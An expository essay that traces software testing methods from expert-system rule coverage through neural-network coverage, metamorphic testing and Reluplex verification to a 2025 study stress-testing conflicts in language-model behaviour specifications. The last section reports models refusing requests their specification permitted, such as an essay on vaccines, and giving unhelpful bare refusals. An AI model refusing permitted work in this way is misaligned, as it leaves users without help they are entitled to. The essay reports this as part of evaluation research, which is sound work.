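A test case cannot reveal a wrong conclusion in a rule it never fires. Barr (1997), in *Applications of Rule-Base Coverage Measures to Expert System Evaluation*, complained that developers usually reported a system's score as if it applied to the whole rule base, even though the tests had covered only part of it. Barr's tool, TRUBAC, drew the rules as a graph from facts to final conclusions and recorded which links each test case used. The simplest of its five measures required one test for each final conclusion, and the strictest required the tests to use every link. If a section went unused, either the tests were incomplete or the rules were unnecessary, and a developer or expert had to decide which.

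The French tool SYCOJET generated the test cases too. It worked out which inputs led to each conclusion, much as KB-Reducer did, then chose inputs that would fire a requested share of the rules. Its first version assumed that the inference engine would draw every conclusion the rules allowed. *Test Case Generation Using KBS Strategy* (Vignollet and Lelouche, 1993) investigated how to account for the engine's actual strategy, which most rule checkers ignored.

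High coverage took a lot of computing time. On a slow workstation, SYCOJET took 19.5 hours to analyse the 207-rule system in the Savoie study and another 17.5 hours to generate 38 test cases that fired 46 percent of the rules. Higher coverage also did not always reveal more faults. Preece, Talbot and Vignollet report in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems* that in one of the three faulty versions, the tests with 46 percent coverage found fewer faults than those with 37.5 percent.

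In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) applied Barr's complaint to neural networks, arguing that an ordinary test set might exercise only a small part of what a network had learned. They counted a neuron as activated if its output exceeded a chosen threshold, and defined neuron coverage as the share of neurons that at least one test activates. In their example, a picture of a red car activates five of a network's eight neurons, a coverage of 62.5 percent.

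Engineers needed a new measure because code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, is almost useless for a neural network. In a study of 15 networks, ten random inputs ran every line of code in each network but never activated more than 34 percent of the neurons. In one large image network, they activated only 0.3 percent.

DeepXplore generates tests by comparing several networks that do the same job:

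1. It takes an unlabelled image that all the networks put in the same class.
2. It picks one network at random, along with a neuron that no test has activated.
3. It adjusts the image in small steps to make that network less confident of the class, keep the others confident, and raise the neuron's output.
4. It limits each step to realistic changes, such as darkening the whole image.
5. When the chosen network disagrees with the others, it saves the image as a test.

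In the third step, the program tries to increase

(sum of the other networks' confidence) − λ₁ × (chosen network's confidence) + λ₂ × (neuron's output),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of each goal. The method found thousands of disagreements. One driving network turned left for a photograph of a road, but turned right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version.

Pei and colleagues also ran the search with and without the coverage goal. With the goal, coverage rose by only one or two percentage points, and the search found fewer disagreements in all three trials, in one case 776 instead of 871. They considered this a worthwhile trade-off because the images were more varied and less likely to repeat the same fault.

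### Whether neuron coverage predicts faults

Later studies of coverage criteria were mostly unfavourable. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that high-coverage tests had probably found faults because their designers were searching for adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a network fail), with little help from the coverage itself.

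In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks and compared each set's neuron coverage with how often its altered images fooled the network. Only 2 of the 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, while 33 showed a negative one. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) applied a more elaborate measure to 200 test sets of 1,000 images each and found a correlation of −0.54 between coverage and the share of adversarial images. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached a similar conclusion about robustness, a network's resistance to such alterations.

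Adversarial examples are a poor substitute for the mistakes a network makes in ordinary use. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that a test set made only of adversarial examples could expose many failures and still leave most normal situations untested. A low correlation between coverage and successful attacks therefore does not prove that coverage is worthless. But *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults that tests revealed, and also concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of faults. The best evidence for coverage comes from *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which found that tests guided by coverage exposed defects that retraining on ordinary adversarial examples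 did not repair.

Another problem is that coverage depends on the chosen threshold, whereas a rule either fires or does not. In an example from Harel-Canada and colleagues, the same input covers 67 percent of a small network with a threshold of 0 but 17 percent with one of 0.75. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed a measure without a threshold, based on how widely the neurons' outputs vary.

Kim and colleagues show that measuring coverage by variance creates a different problem, because adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had proposed ignoring any test that lowered the figure, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the other two tests are ignored and the final figure is 100. If +5 and −5 come first,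 all four tests count and it is 62.5. In experiments on real networks, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10.42 percent. Rule coverage has neither problem, because a rule that has fired in any test stays covered.

Rule coverage and neuron coverage both derive from coverage measures for conventional software, as Barr and Pei et al. respectively acknowledge. Rule coverage is easier to act on because an unfired rule has explicit conditions, so an expert can describe a case that would test it and judge the answer. An inactive neuron seldom has a meaning anyone could use this way, and a network's mistake may depend on the exact values of many neurons that other tests have already activated.

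Seeding faults is a more direct way to compare tests, and machine learning researchers have a version of it. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes DeepMutation, which deliberately alters trained networks, and Kim and colleagues use altered networks as stand-ins for real faults. In the Savoie research, different people created each set of faults, and they ignored what the tools could detect. The same precaution would be useful here, since a test method can otherwise score well simply because its designers chose faults that suit it.

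### Tests without a known right answer

SYCOJET could generate inputs but not the answers a system should give. To get those answers, a developer needed an expert or a trusted version of the program. In *A Framework for Validation of Rule-Based Systems* (2002), Knauf, Gonzalez and Abel still compared the system's answers with those of human experts.

DeepXplore uses other networks in place of the experts. This is far cheaper, but networks trained on the same data can share a mistake. If three networks had all learned from the pneumonia records that asthma lowers a patient's risk, their predictions would agree, and DeepXplore would not detect the error.

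Metamorphic testing, which software researchers introduced in the 1990s, requires neither experts nor a second system. The tester states how the output should respond to a change in the input. The darkened road photograph can serve as an example:

1. Run the network on the original photograph. Suppose it steers 12 degrees to the left.
2. Darken the photograph slightly and run the network again. Suppose it now steers 9 degrees to the right.
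3. Compare the difference with a tolerance chosen in advance, such as 5 degrees. Here the difference is 21 degrees, so the network fails.

If a driving network gives different steering angles for an original and an altered image of the same road, at least one angle must be wrong, so a tester can detect the error without knowing the correct angle. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe two programs that test networks this way. DeepTest applies a range of image transformations, and DeepRoad uses a generative network to add rain or snow.

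A network that always steers straight ahead will pass these tests, so the tester also needs some cases with known answers. The stated relation may also hold only within limits, since a photograph that is too dark no longer shows the road. A tester who sets such a limit should record the reason for it, or a later engineer may mistake an acceptable failure for a fault or extend the exception too far.

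For language, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published a similar method called CheckList in 2020. It organizes tests by ability, such as understanding negation, and uses three kinds of test. For a program that judges whether a review is favourable, they might be:

| Kind of test | Example | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The food was not good" | Unfavourable |
| Invariance | Replace "Chicago" with "Dallas" in a review | No change |
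| Directional expectation | Add "I will never go back" to a review | No more favourable than before |

Ribeiro and colleagues found that practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not. A team responsible for a commercial product also found new bugs in a model it had already tested extensively.

In practice, these tests are partial specifications. For example, a directional test could require that asthma never lower a patient's predicted risk. The closest older method is sensitivity analysis, in which simulation and expert-system developers varied an input and checked whether the output responded sensibly. The newer methods differ mainly in scale, because a program can create thousands of variations from one template. Interviewing experts, as knowledge engineers did, would be a good way to collect the requirements.

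The Savoie study found that different methods caught different faults. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl similarly argue in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that measures based on a network's structure give more assurance when combined with measures that do not depend on it.

### Proving that a network never does something

Unlike a test, a proof has to cover every permitted input. For a small network, an engineer can work one out by hand.

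Suppose a bank requires that a risk score never exceed 1. The inputs are missed payments (m) and card debt (c), each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network has two neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, m + c − 1)
- h₂ = max(0, m − c)
- score = h₁ + h₂

Neither neuron's output can exceed 1, so the score cannot exceed 2. This quick estimate is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. A more exact method is to consider separately the cases in which each neuron is "on" (its sum is positive) or "off" (its output is zero).

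| h₁ | h₂ | Formula for the score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | m + c − 1 | 1 |
| off | on | m − c | 1 |
| on | on | 2m − 1 | 1 |

Within each row the formula is linear, so a standard algorithm can find the row's highest score. No row has a score above 1, which proves that the requirement holds for every permitted applicant. If the bank had set the limit at 0.8, an applicant in the third row with m = 1 and c = 0 would be a counterexample, with a score of 1.

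Checking every case is difficult because the number of cases doubles with each neuron. A network with 300 neurons of this kind has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these cannot occur, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Neurons can compute the logical operations "and", "or" and "not", so a network can encode any logic puzzle. Deciding whether the network can produce a certain output is therefore as hard as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution. Computer scientists call such problems NP-complete.

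Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published in 2017, postpones the splitting for as long as possible. It searches for a counterexample in three stages:

1. It solves the linear equations while ignoring the requirement that each neuron output zero when its sum is negative.
2. It looks for neurons whose values break that requirement and repairs them one at a time.
3. If it has to repair the same neuron too often, it splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for that neuron.

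If every case turns out to be impossible, no counterexample exists and Reluplex has proved the property.

Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 networks from an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 neurons and selected one of five instructions, such as a strong left turn or "clear of conflict". The networks replaced a table of advice that took up about two gigabytes of memory. One property, which applied to 42 of the networks, was that a network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for all 42. It found counterexamples to some other properties and ran out of time on a few.

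Reluplex works much like EVA, Lockheed's rule checker, which also started from the assumption that something forbidden had happened and searched for an input that would cause it. Reluplex needed new mathematics because EVA's theorem prover worked on logical statements and could not handle hundreds of weighted sums.

Researchers have compared such verifiers in an annual competition since 2020, which has encouraged rapid improvement. Expert-system checkers never had a shared contest like it. Leading entries such as α,β-CROWN start with quick estimates, like the bound of 2 in the bank's example, and split neurons only where those estimates are too loose. The 2022 competition included an image network with 138 million weights, although some of the properties checked on it concerned changes to a single pixel. Many competition properties cover only small changes to one image, whereas the collision-avoidance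 property covered a whole class of situations.

By 2025, the largest openly available language models had about a trillion weights, roughly 7,000 times as many. Size is one obstacle, and specification is another. An engineer can express "directly ahead and approaching" as limits on a few numbers, but nobody has a comparable formula for "harmful advice". *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020) lists specifications that are "inherently difficult to pin down" among the reasons many software engineering methods do not carry over directly to deep learning.

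When a network is too large for a proof, engineers can put a smaller program around it. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a "safety shield" that checks each action a network proposes and replaces any that breaks a written safety rule. The proof then has to cover only the shield. If the shield consists of if-then rules, engineers can use the old expert-system checkers to look for conflicts and gaps, but they must still test whether the rules describe safe behaviour.

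### Conflicts in the principles given to language models

AI companies write long documents that describe how their language models should behave, and use them in training. Like the rules in a rule base, the principles in such a document can conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for these conflicts by giving models requests that set one value against another.

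Zhang and colleagues started with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that made it hard to satisfy both values, plus versions in which the user clearly favoured one of them. One request asked for a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing would halve its costs. After removing failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 requests.

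Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. Another model scored how far each answer favoured each value, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly in favour). The measure of disagreement was the standard deviation of the scores, using whichever of the two values gave the larger figure. If five models score 6, 6, 3, 3 and 2 on one value, for example, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is

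√[(4 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 4) / 5] ≈ 1.67.

Zhang and colleagues treated 1.5 or more as high disagreement. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

To connect disagreement with faults in a document, the researchers used OpenAI's specification, the only detailed one they found publicly available. Three language models judged by majority vote whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. An answer failed if the judges considered it non-compliant or ambiguous.

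| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one model failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is more informative. When five models give very different answers, at least one is likely to be acceptable. If all of them fail, the document may have made success impossible. In a further comparison, all five failed on 9.7 percent of the requests with the most disagreement and on 0.7 percent of those with the least.

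One conflict was between an instruction to "assume best intentions" and the document's safety restrictions. If a user asks for information with both legitimate research uses and dangerous ones, answering may break the safety restrictions, while refusing assumes the worst of the user. This is a conflict in the expert-system sense. It also resembles overlapping rows in a decision table and could be resolved the same way, by stating which principle takes priority.

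The study also found something like a missing rule in the specification, which did not distinguish helpful refusals from unhelpful ones. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others only refused, but the judges passed them all.

The method of finding these faults is new, however. A rule checker examines only the rules, whereas the stress test runs the models and infers a conflict from their behaviour. That inference can be wrong, because a difficult request might cause both disagreement and failure even if the document is clear, and training can fail to make a model follow a clear instruction. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification said that no topic was off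 limits. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a tension between principles, but it could equally be a failure of training.

The judges' ratings were also uncertain. Pairs of judges agreed on 68 to 77 percent of answers, and the version of kappa for three judges was 0.42, which indicates moderate agreement. In one case, a model declined to reveal a bank's private lending formula and gave a simplified example instead. One judge approved, while another objected that the answer lacked a warning about financial advice. Zhang and colleagues use such disagreements to find unclear wording, but they also make the reported failure rates less exact.

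Fault seeding could measure how well the stress test works. Researchers could insert known contradictions into copies of a behaviour document, give each copy to a model as instructions, and count how many of the contradictions the test finds. They could also leave some copies unchanged to measure false alarms. The results might not fully apply to models trained on the document, since these models would only read it.

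Some conflicts will remain because the company has accepted them. It may prefer, for example, to let a model use judgement about ambiguous research requests. The designers of the ONCOCIN checker and EVA wanted their programs to store such decisions. A company could likewise record the request that exposed a conflict, the response it chose and the reason. Testers could then set aside settled cases in the next stress test, and reviewers could see when a new principle reopened one.
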